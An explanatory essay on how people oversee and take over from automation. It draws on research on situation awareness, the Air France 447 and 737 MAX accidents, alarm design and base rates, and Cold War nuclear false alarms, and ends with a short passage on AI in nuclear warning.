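Most driving experiments count a driver who turns the wheel two seconds after a takeover request as having taken over, even if she has not checked for a car beside her. To avoid a crash, she also has to know what the traffic is doing, choose a suitable manoeuvre and carry it out well. These steps often take longer than the first input, and some people never complete them, however much time they have.

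### What designers leave to the overseer

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem can get worse as automation improves. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control flows, temperatures and pressures. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks include handling rare failures, which is the hardest part of the job. Operators also lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

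An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may have become a beginner by the time she takes over. If the process then swings, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her own corrections are causing it. She also needs more skill than usual, because operators usually have to take over when something is wrong.

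An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. In 1983, many people overseeing automated plants had once run them by hand, but she warned that later generations would not have that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge reported that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once gets no such period and must act on very little information. Bainbridge therefore wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. When failures develop slightly more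 slowly, operators can gain time with a response they have practised until it needs no thought, such as a pilot's go-around.

Monitoring does little to keep people ready. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

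Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power from one engine over the Pacific in the 1980s. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could, so the crew learned of the problem only when the aircraft was already going out of control. It fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

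### What happens when the automation stops

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of being out of the loop. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommended or chose the answer. When it failed, people who had let it make every decision took longer to decide for themselves than people who had been working by hand. They had taken in the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had been passively following the system's decisions.

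Kaber and Endsley later had 30 students remove moving targets from a screen before the targets reached the centre. They compared ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. In some runs, the computer handed full control back to the student for a minute at three random moments. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), students did best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions for them. But when the automation failed, students recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

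Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), having tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then compared the two rankings. A score of +1 means the most automated condition always did best, and −1 means it always did worst. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it stopped and people had to do the task by hand.

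The drawback seemed greatest when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. Among experiments that compared these two forms of help, the average score after a failure was −0.90, but only two experiments measured it. The scores show only the direction of an effect, so a designer cannot use them to work out how many extra seconds an overseer will need. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks.

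Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professional crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews used a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation. They handled failures no worse with more automation, and one measure of their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

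Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a fair test. The part that failed was a relief valve in the simulated plant, while the procedure system kept working and may have helped the crews find the fault. The awareness measure showed whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what those readings were. Operators' ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. The point about the valve is convincing, because a fault in the plant is different from a failure of the computer that helps operators deal with it. But overseers face both kinds of failure, and the simulator study is relevant to the first. There is still little evidence on how much experts' performance suffers when the automation itself fails.

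Some researchers think better displays can help. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), Endsley recommends displays that make a handover to the human very obvious and let the person understand and predict what the automation will do. Such displays should help with the problem she and Kiris found, in which participants had the facts but didn't grasp what they meant. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the lumberjack effect, but it included too few experiments to rule that out.

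Even a clear display helps only if the overseer is looking at it. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which overseers become less likely to notice critical information, and less able to take over, as automation becomes more reliable.

### How long awareness takes to return

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people can build a picture of traffic from scratch. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and judged their relative speeds.

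Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who makes her first input after 2.7 seconds, the average in the driving experiments, may therefore start steering several seconds before she knows where the other cars are. She may need even longer to judge which of them is catching up.

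*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* reports a simulator experiment on whether drivers look for dangers that are not yet visible, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. Drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before such a hazard. They needed about 8 seconds to anticipate it as well as people who had been driving all along.

Vlakveld and others compared warnings of 4 and 6 seconds in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a paper from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Those with 4 seconds of warning looked at 29% of the hidden hazards, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%. The two extra seconds made a large difference, but drivers given 6 seconds still missed more than half of the hazards.

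Good awareness does not guarantee a good decision either. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the video test with a stationary car ahead in some clips and asked people whether to brake, swerve or carry on. Those who reconstructed the traffic more accurately were only somewhat more likely to choose well. In the shortest clips (one second), people also reconstructed the rest of the traffic less accurately when there was a stationary car ahead, probably because they stared at it instead of checking the mirror.

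### Is 20 seconds too long for a lunar landing?

Tooker, Iller and colleagues (2022) write in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Technology for Moon Landings* that pilots in formation flight take about 20 seconds after a manoeuvre to regain full situation awareness. They argue that this is too long for an astronaut taking over a landing on the Moon or Mars.

Their conference abstract gives no data or reference for the figure, and formation flight may be a poor guide to lunar landing. A pilot flying close to other jets has to track several moving aircraft, whereas a lunar lander usually descends alone over stationary ground. The formation pilot has also been flying throughout, so the example does not measure how long it takes to take over from automation. Still, 20 seconds is a plausible guess, since people watching traffic were still improving their estimates of speed after that long.

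Whether 20 seconds is too long to spend regaining awareness depends on when the handover starts. Neil Armstrong selected partly manual control 2 minutes 19 seconds before touchdown, so he would still have had almost two minutes left after a 20-second delay. He needed less than 20 seconds because he had already been watching the ground. At 100 feet, the lander was about 29 seconds from the surface. A pilot who took over there and kept the same descent rate would have had 9 seconds left after regaining awareness, too little time to move 50 metres sideways, which takes 26 seconds at a tilt of 10 degrees.

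"Full awareness" also covers several things a pilot has to know, and the pilot may know some better than others. *A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance* uses data from a simulated lunar landing and treats awareness as the pilot's uncertainty about each reading. When pilots switch from autopilot to manual control, they concentrate on what they need for steering and become less certain about lower-priority readings. A pilot may therefore have the craft's tilt under control within seconds but have lost track of another reading.

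Tooker and colleagues are developing a possible remedy, a garment that vibrates against the torso to convey height, speed and direction. They expect it to make the switch to manual control almost instantaneous. It could well help a pilot when dust blocks the view, but it would not show where the boulders are.

### Startle, surprise and lost practice

Annemarie Landman and her colleagues, in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017), distinguish between two reactions that accident reports often treat as one. *Startle* is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up and attention jumps to the source. *Surprise* is the reaction to a mismatch between what someone expected and what they observed. A pilot who quietly notices that the aircraft is climbing when it should be level is surprised without being startled.

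Startle usually passes quickly, while surprise can last until the pilot finds an explanation that fits. If the first explanation is wrong, the pilot may notice mainly the evidence that supports it. A rule such as waiting a moment before touching the controls may therefore help with startle but do little to correct a mistaken explanation.

Landman and her colleagues also had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The pilots had just practised the procedure, yet they departed from it more often when the stall surprised them. They were equally skilled in both cases, so the difference came from not expecting the stall.

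In 2013, Stephen Casner and his colleagues found a similar problem with airline training. They gave experienced Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies in a simulator, presented either as in their regular training or at an unexpected moment. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but less appropriately and less consistently to the unexpected ones. A pilot who passes a test knowing what is coming has shown only that she can carry out the procedure.

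A second experiment by Casner's group, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), partly contradicts Bainbridge. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even those who said they rarely flew by hand could scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next, and recognising faulty instruments.

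So the pilots had kept their manual flying skills better than the thinking skills needed to guide them. But these pilots had learned to fly by hand years earlier, and Bainbridge expected that reserve of skill to run out. The result may be less reassuring for someone who has used automation from the beginning. It also suggests that an hour of hand-flying on a clear day, with every instrument working, would practise manual control, the skill that needs practice least.

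### Air France 447: minutes without a diagnosis

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what happened next in its 2012 final report.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Ice crystals block the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnects |
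| 1 s | The pilot flying says he has the controls; soon he is pulling the nose up |
| 11 s | The other pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 s | A stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 5 s | The aircraft reaches its highest point, near 38,000 ft |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; within seconds, the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 15 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose a little, and the warning starts again |
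| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board |

A pilot took the controls in about a second, which is excellent by the measure used in driving experiments, but his first actions created the emergency. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the aircraft could have flown through that minute at a steady angle and power. The airline had a procedure for this fault, but according to the BEA, the co-pilots had never trained for it at high altitude or practised flying the aircraft by hand there.

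The crew never identified the stall, although the aircraft was shaking and a synthetic voice had been repeating the word "stall". The BEA suggested several reasons. The warning had already sounded briefly when the speed readings failed, so the pilots might have taken it for another false signal. They had rarely heard the warning in training. Shaking can also suggest that an aircraft is flying too fast, which requires the opposite response to a stall. And the flight director, a guide on the main display that shows the pilot where to point the aircraft, at times guided them to raise the nose.

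The stall warning then became misleading. Its designers had made it ignore the angle of the wing whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the angle sensors are unreliable at such low speeds. The aircraft was now falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below this limit. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. When he pulled up again, it stopped. A crew that already understood the stall could have made sense of this, but one still searching for an explanation could easily conclude that lowering the nose was a mistake.

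The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in the early mistakes and in the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Under Landman's distinction between startle and surprise, startle might account for abrupt movements in the first few seconds, but it can hardly explain four minutes of misunderstanding. The prolonged misunderstanding looks more like unresolved surprise.

The crew also had less useful time than the table suggests. The BEA thought that once the stall had fully developed, only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft. Recovery would have been easiest in the first 46 seconds. The captain returned about a minute after that, when the most informative warning was about to stop, and had only seconds to understand a situation that his colleagues had been unable to make sense of.

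### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail, or stabiliser. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle properly at steep angles. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the air, so a fault in it could start MCAS in normal flight. MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds. If the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop it for good, the crew had to use two other switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

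Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond in about four seconds, according to a 2020 report on the aircraft by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The stabiliser would have moved 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten, so the slower pilot would face more than twice the displacement.

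The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the moving stabiliser without the other effects of a faulty sensor. In both accidents, a faulty sensor also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and led to warnings that the speed and height readings disagreed. Each alarm gave the pilots a reason to look elsewhere. They had several problems and did not know that these had a common cause, whereas Boeing's four-second figure was for a pilot with only one problem.

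Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know the system existed. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain countered MCAS's nose-down movements more than 20 times over about six minutes. His corrections were prompt and in the right direction, but the crew never used the cut-out switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo the nose-down movements. The aircraft crashed into the sea soon afterwards, and all 189 people on board died.

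The same aircraft had developed the same fault the evening before, with a different crew. That crew cut the power to the stabiliser after a few minutes and flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, could watch the problem without having to fly.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had more information than the crew in the first accident, because Boeing and the FAA had since published instructions. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, MCAS first moved the stabilizer at 05:40:00, and the first officer called for the cut-out switches at 05:40:35. He had diagnosed the problem correctly within 35 seconds, while the stick shaker was active throughout.

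It was also too slow for the next step. With the power off, the pilots had to turn the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying so fast that the air loads made the wheel too hard to move. About two and a half minutes later, the crew apparently restored the power to use the electric trim. MCAS started again and pushed the aircraft into its final dive. Reducing thrust would have kept the loads lower, and the American investigators put more weight than the Ethiopians did on the crew's failure to do so. But a crew busy with false warnings and a heavy control column may easily overlook the engines.

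### When more time would have helped

The Ethiopian crew ran short of time. If they had cut the power after five seconds instead of 35, the stabiliser would have been closer to its proper position and the speed lower, giving them a better chance of turning the wheel. An earlier warning that named the faulty sensor might have had the same effect. By contrast, starting higher would have given the pilots of Air France 447 more minutes in the same stall, but no reason to change their minds about what was wrong.

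The NRC's formula for combining lateness with mistakes can show how the balance between the two shifts as available time grows. Suppose that 10% of crews settle on a wrong explanation and never abandon it, while the rest reach the right one in a time that is lognormally distributed, with a median of 20 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.7. With 30 seconds available, 35% of all crews fail. With a minute, 15% fail. With four minutes, the share falls to 10%, and more time doesn't reduce it further. At first, an earlier warning helps most. After about a minute, the remaining failures come mostly from crews who have misunderstood the problem, and they need a clearer display, different training or help from someone who sees the situation differently.

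The numbers are invented, and the line between the two groups is less sharp in reality. Lion Air 610's captain had six minutes, but he had to devote much of his attention to repeated corrections to hold the aircraft level. The third pilot on the previous evening's flight did not have that burden. An extra person can therefore diagnose the problem while the crew is too busy to do so, provided that he arrives before the evidence has become as confusing as it was when Air France 447's captain returned to the cockpit.

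## Early warnings that may be false

Designers can give people more time by making an alarm sound earlier, but earlier alarms are usually false more often. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded briefly before the aircraft had stalled, which may be one reason the pilots did not believe it later. On STS-93, a false hydrogen reading stopped a launch that could have gone ahead.

Jones's MIT thesis on collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that giving drivers more time and distance makes them more likely to avoid a hazard, but also makes more of the alerts unnecessary. Some unnecessary alerts are sensor errors, in which something harmless is detected as a hazard. Others are for real hazards that go away by themselves, such as a pedestrian who walks towards the road and stops at the kerb. A better sensor would make fewer errors, but it still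 could not show four seconds ahead whether the pedestrian will stop.

An alarm system measures something, such as the distance to the car in front or the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and sounds when the measurement passes a set value, the *threshold*. An alarm during a hazard is a *hit*, an alarm without a hazard is a *false alarm*, and silence during a hazard is a *miss*. A threshold that is easier to reach produces more hits but also more false alarms. Designers of safety systems usually choose such a threshold because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

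Suppose the measurements follow one bell curve when there is no hazard and another, centered on a higher value, when there is a hazard. If the peaks are 4.65 standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Suppose the alarm then has to sound earlier, when the peaks are only 3.97 standard deviations apart. The designer can still catch 99% of hazards by accepting a false-alarm rate of 5%, or keep the rate at 1% and catch only 95%.

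### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because that rate is a share of the harmless cases, which may vastly outnumber the hazards. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases and that the alarm detects 99% of hazards. A million cases then include 100 hazards, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, or 9,999 times. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real.

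| Alarm | Hazards caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later, with stronger evidence | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| Earlier, catching as many hazards | 99 | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |
| Earlier, with the same false-alarm rate | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because car collisions are so rare, even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn drivers when no collision is imminent.

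The calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies them by 99, which makes them about 1 to 101. If a second sensor with the same rates also detects the hazard, the odds rise by another factor of 99 and become about even. A third makes them about 97 to 1. But waiting for another sensor takes time, and an alarm that requires two sensors to agree misses about 2 hazards in 100 instead of 1. The calculation assumes that the sensors err independently. If both send their data through the same faulty computer, the second report may add no new evidence.

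An alarm that is usually false can still be worth obeying. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, acting makes sense when

*p* × (harm prevented) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of acting needlessly).

If only 1 alarm in 102 is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in the real case is more than 101 times the harm done by a needless response. Braking gently or holding a countdown may easily meet this condition. An action that would be disastrous if the alarm were false needs far stronger evidence.

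### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. As an invented example, suppose an alarm catches 99% of hazards but people act on only 60% of its alerts. They respond in time to 59% of hazards. If the alarm's threshold is raised so that it catches 95% of hazards and people act on 90% of its alerts, they respond in time to 86%.

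Psychologists usually explain the effect as a loss of trust, but Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that other research failed to confirm this. In their own experiment, people's perception of the alarm system predicted how often they responded to it. Ignoring an alarm may therefore reflect a reasonable judgment about how often it has been right, but it is still dangerous if the next alarm is real.

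People respond better to an alarm if they can check it against the underlying data. In four laboratory experiments, access to such data greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. But the workload from other tasks affected this result, and people checking an alarm may neglect the rest of their work.

Another remedy is a *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels to show how strong the evidence is. Take the earlier alarm that catches 99% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and add a second threshold that only 0.1% of harmless cases pass. The same 50,094 alarms then fall into two groups:

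| Level | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible" | 18 | 48,995 | 1 in 2,700 |
| "Likely" | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

The overseer can now respond differently to each level, although the sensor is no better. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, report that three-level alarms have helped people make more accurate decisions than on-off alarms. They also tested a four-level version, but more levels may bring little benefit if people respond the same way to the two lowest levels and the same way to the two highest.

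### A warning system built in stages

The US missile warning system used similar levels during the Cold War, and people decided when to move from one to the next. Hart and Goldwater described the system for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The data went to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles.

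If the data suggested a threat, officers at the four posts held a conference by telephone. There were three kinds:

| Conference | Who took part | Times held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers and NORAD's commander | 147 for possible threats, 3,703 for routine matters |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
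| Missile attack | All the senior leaders, including the President | 0 |

The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. NORAD evaluated about two possible threats a week, none of which was an attack. One of the four threat assessments followed a real launch in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines for training. The sensors correctly detected the launch, but nobody could yet tell where one of the missiles was going, and its early path suggested it might land in the United States.

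During a threat assessment, commanders could take reversible steps, such as sending crews to their bombers and starting the engines. Hart and Goldwater defended this because the bombers may not get away in time if commanders wait for certainty. The practice follows the rule for acting on doubtful alarms, since starting the engines needlessly does little harm.

### The minutes before a launch order

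*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive, so that the enemy cannot destroy them in their silos. The alternative is to wait for the explosions and retaliate with whatever survives, such as missiles on submarines. According to *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994), satellites that could detect an attack almost immediately were vital to launch on warning in both the United States and Russia.

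Hart and Goldwater gave the flight time of an intercontinental missile as about 30 minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives the warning time from each type of sensor. It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former official who later headed the CIA, in which the President has three to seven minutes to decide. Together, these figures give a rough timetable for an attack from Soviet territory:

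| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | Satellites detect the missiles |
| About 15 minutes | Radars in the north detect them too |
| After the threat assessment | The President decides, in 3 to 7 minutes |
| About 30 minutes | The first warheads arrive |

If officers wait for the radars, about 15 minutes are left. The President's decision takes 3 to 7 minutes, which leaves 8 to 12 minutes to reach the President, send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. There is therefore barely enough time for a second type of sensor to confirm the attack before the decision.

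Missiles from submarines near the coast leave much less time. The radar system that watched for them in the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning, and the President's decision alone would use that up. Such missiles could also destroy command posts and sensors before slower missiles arrived, which pressures leaders to decide while they still can.

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so an attack by missile can only be stopped before launch. The engines burn for only the first few minutes, and the warheads then coast to their targets without power. Engineers fit test missiles with a flight termination system like those on space rockets, but armed forces leave it off the missiles they keep ready for war, partly because an enemy might find a way to trigger it. Bombers can turn round after take-off. In 1980, American bombers needed a direct order from the President to fly past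 a set line in the far north, and would not attack without it.

### The alarms of 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a call from the Pentagon woke William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) described the call in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski. A radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense but decided against it because no second radar had detected the missile and the predicted time of impact was already passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

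Odom noted that he could have connected the President immediately, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. A faster telephone line would not have helped, because the officers lacked enough evidence and had no time to get more.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much worse. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained it to Carter in a memo enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). His account, with the flights that the National Security Archive adds, gives this sequence:

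| Time after the alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Screens at several command posts show a mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice that the attack does not match the data they receive directly from the sensors |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's own officers begin to find inconsistencies |
| Under 6 minutes | A threat assessment conference concludes that the alarm is false |
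| During the alert | Ten fighters take off, as does the President's airborne command post, without the President |

The officers succeeded because they had a second source of information. The satellites and radars were working normally, and none showed a missile. Over 200 missiles were supposedly in flight, so the lack of any detection was strong evidence of a false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the most important thing the US warning satellites have done so far is show that nobody had launched anything.

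Software for testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack had reached the live warning display. Newspapers incorrectly reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD then built a software-testing centre separate from the computers that processed real warnings.

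Accounts of the alert also differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, while Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had increased their readiness. According to headlines on another National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The eight minutes are hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six. Brown had access to the people involved but also a reason to reassure the President.

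### A faulty chip and a telephone call

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still had bomber crews start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something else. Within minutes, all the command posts decided that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post was receiving a different picture.

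Hart and Goldwater traced the alarm to a faulty chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts, so its officers could not spot the error. Engineers reproduced the error on 6 June while looking for its cause, and SAC's crews again started their engines. Afterwards, NORAD gave its test messages a different format and added a display of everything it sent. SAC's duty officers no longer had to alert the bombers at every sign of attack, and under most conditions they first compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

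The June alarm may also explain a famous story about the November 1979 one. In Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates placed this in November, and many later accounts do the same, including Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). But the June alarm began at about the right time of night, and a fault that changes zeros to 2s could easily produce 2,200, though not 250. Gates may have combined memories of different alarms. Whichever alarm it was, Brzezinski used some of the little time he had to wait for another call, which kept a false report from reaching the President.

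### September 1983: the sensor was wrong

In November 1979 and June 1980, computers produced the false data, so officers could check it against the satellites. On 26 September 1983, the false data came from Soviet satellites while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | The computer reports the launch of an American missile |
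| Within the next few minutes | It reports four more |
| After about five minutes | Petrov reports a malfunction |
| 23 minutes later, as he recalled it | Nothing has happened, and Petrov knows he was right |

The five-minute figure comes from WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*) that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second of delay took time from the country's leaders. He asked a separate group of operators who watched the satellite data, and they had registered no missiles. But they were only a support service, and his instructions were to pass on the computer's warning. Ground radars could have checked the warning, but they would have detected missiles only later in their flight.

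Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) describes one of his reasons for doubt, which was the small number of missiles. An American first strike would probably have used hundreds, because a few missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. A faulty sensor could report any number. A report of five missiles was therefore better evidence of a fault than of an attack, even though five warnings may feel more convincing than one.

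Petrov could not be certain, and he later said he had decided more on gut feeling than logic. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust. According to RFE/RL, a program that should have filtered out such reflections did not. The same reflection could produce all five reports, so they were not independent. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork.

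It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Some specialists on Soviet forces think that the leaders would have waited for the ground radars, or even for explosions on Soviet territory, before they retaliated. If so, Petrov's report spared them a frightening quarter of an hour but did not decide the outcome. This depends on how a few elderly leaders would have responded to a warning at a time when relations with the United States were very bad, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

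### How reassuring is this record?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly at every step. Peter Huessy uses their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to argue that later writers have exaggerated the danger. Brown made a similar argument to Carter, saying that he expected more false alarms and relied on "human safeguards" to contain them.

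The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks this is too optimistic. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when there was no acute crisis. If relations had been worse, or if the Soviets had been testing a missile at the same time, officers might have found the same screens much more convincing. The odds formula supports Sagan. If the odds of an attack were one in a million, a warning sign that multiplies them by 99 still leaves an attack very unlikely. If they were one in a hundred, the same sign makes an attack almost as likely as not.

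In the late 1970s, the United States made launching while under attack a regular part of its war plans. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, thought this weakened an older safeguard, under which officers first confirmed that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

Precautions can also alarm the other side. If one country starts its bombers' engines, the other may think it is preparing to attack and take precautions of its own. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether alerts could set each other off in this way, an official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

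Frequent false alarms may also make officers too relaxed. The State Department (1979) memo on Brezhnev's letter included a complaint that such alerts were not rare and that people handled them with "complacency". Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could recognise a real attack if it began while they were still looking for the source of false data. During that search, officers might distrust a real warning.

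### AI in nuclear warning

AI might give leaders more time by comparing sensor data faster than people can. In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to dismiss the alarm. If software could do this reliably in one minute, a president with three to seven minutes to decide might instead have eight to twelve. Software could also check for known causes of error, such as the position of the sun behind clouds.

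But the President might not get those extra minutes. Military planners could use them to fire sooner, or to justify a plan that leaves less time for people to intervene. If one country responds faster, its rival may feel it must do the same.

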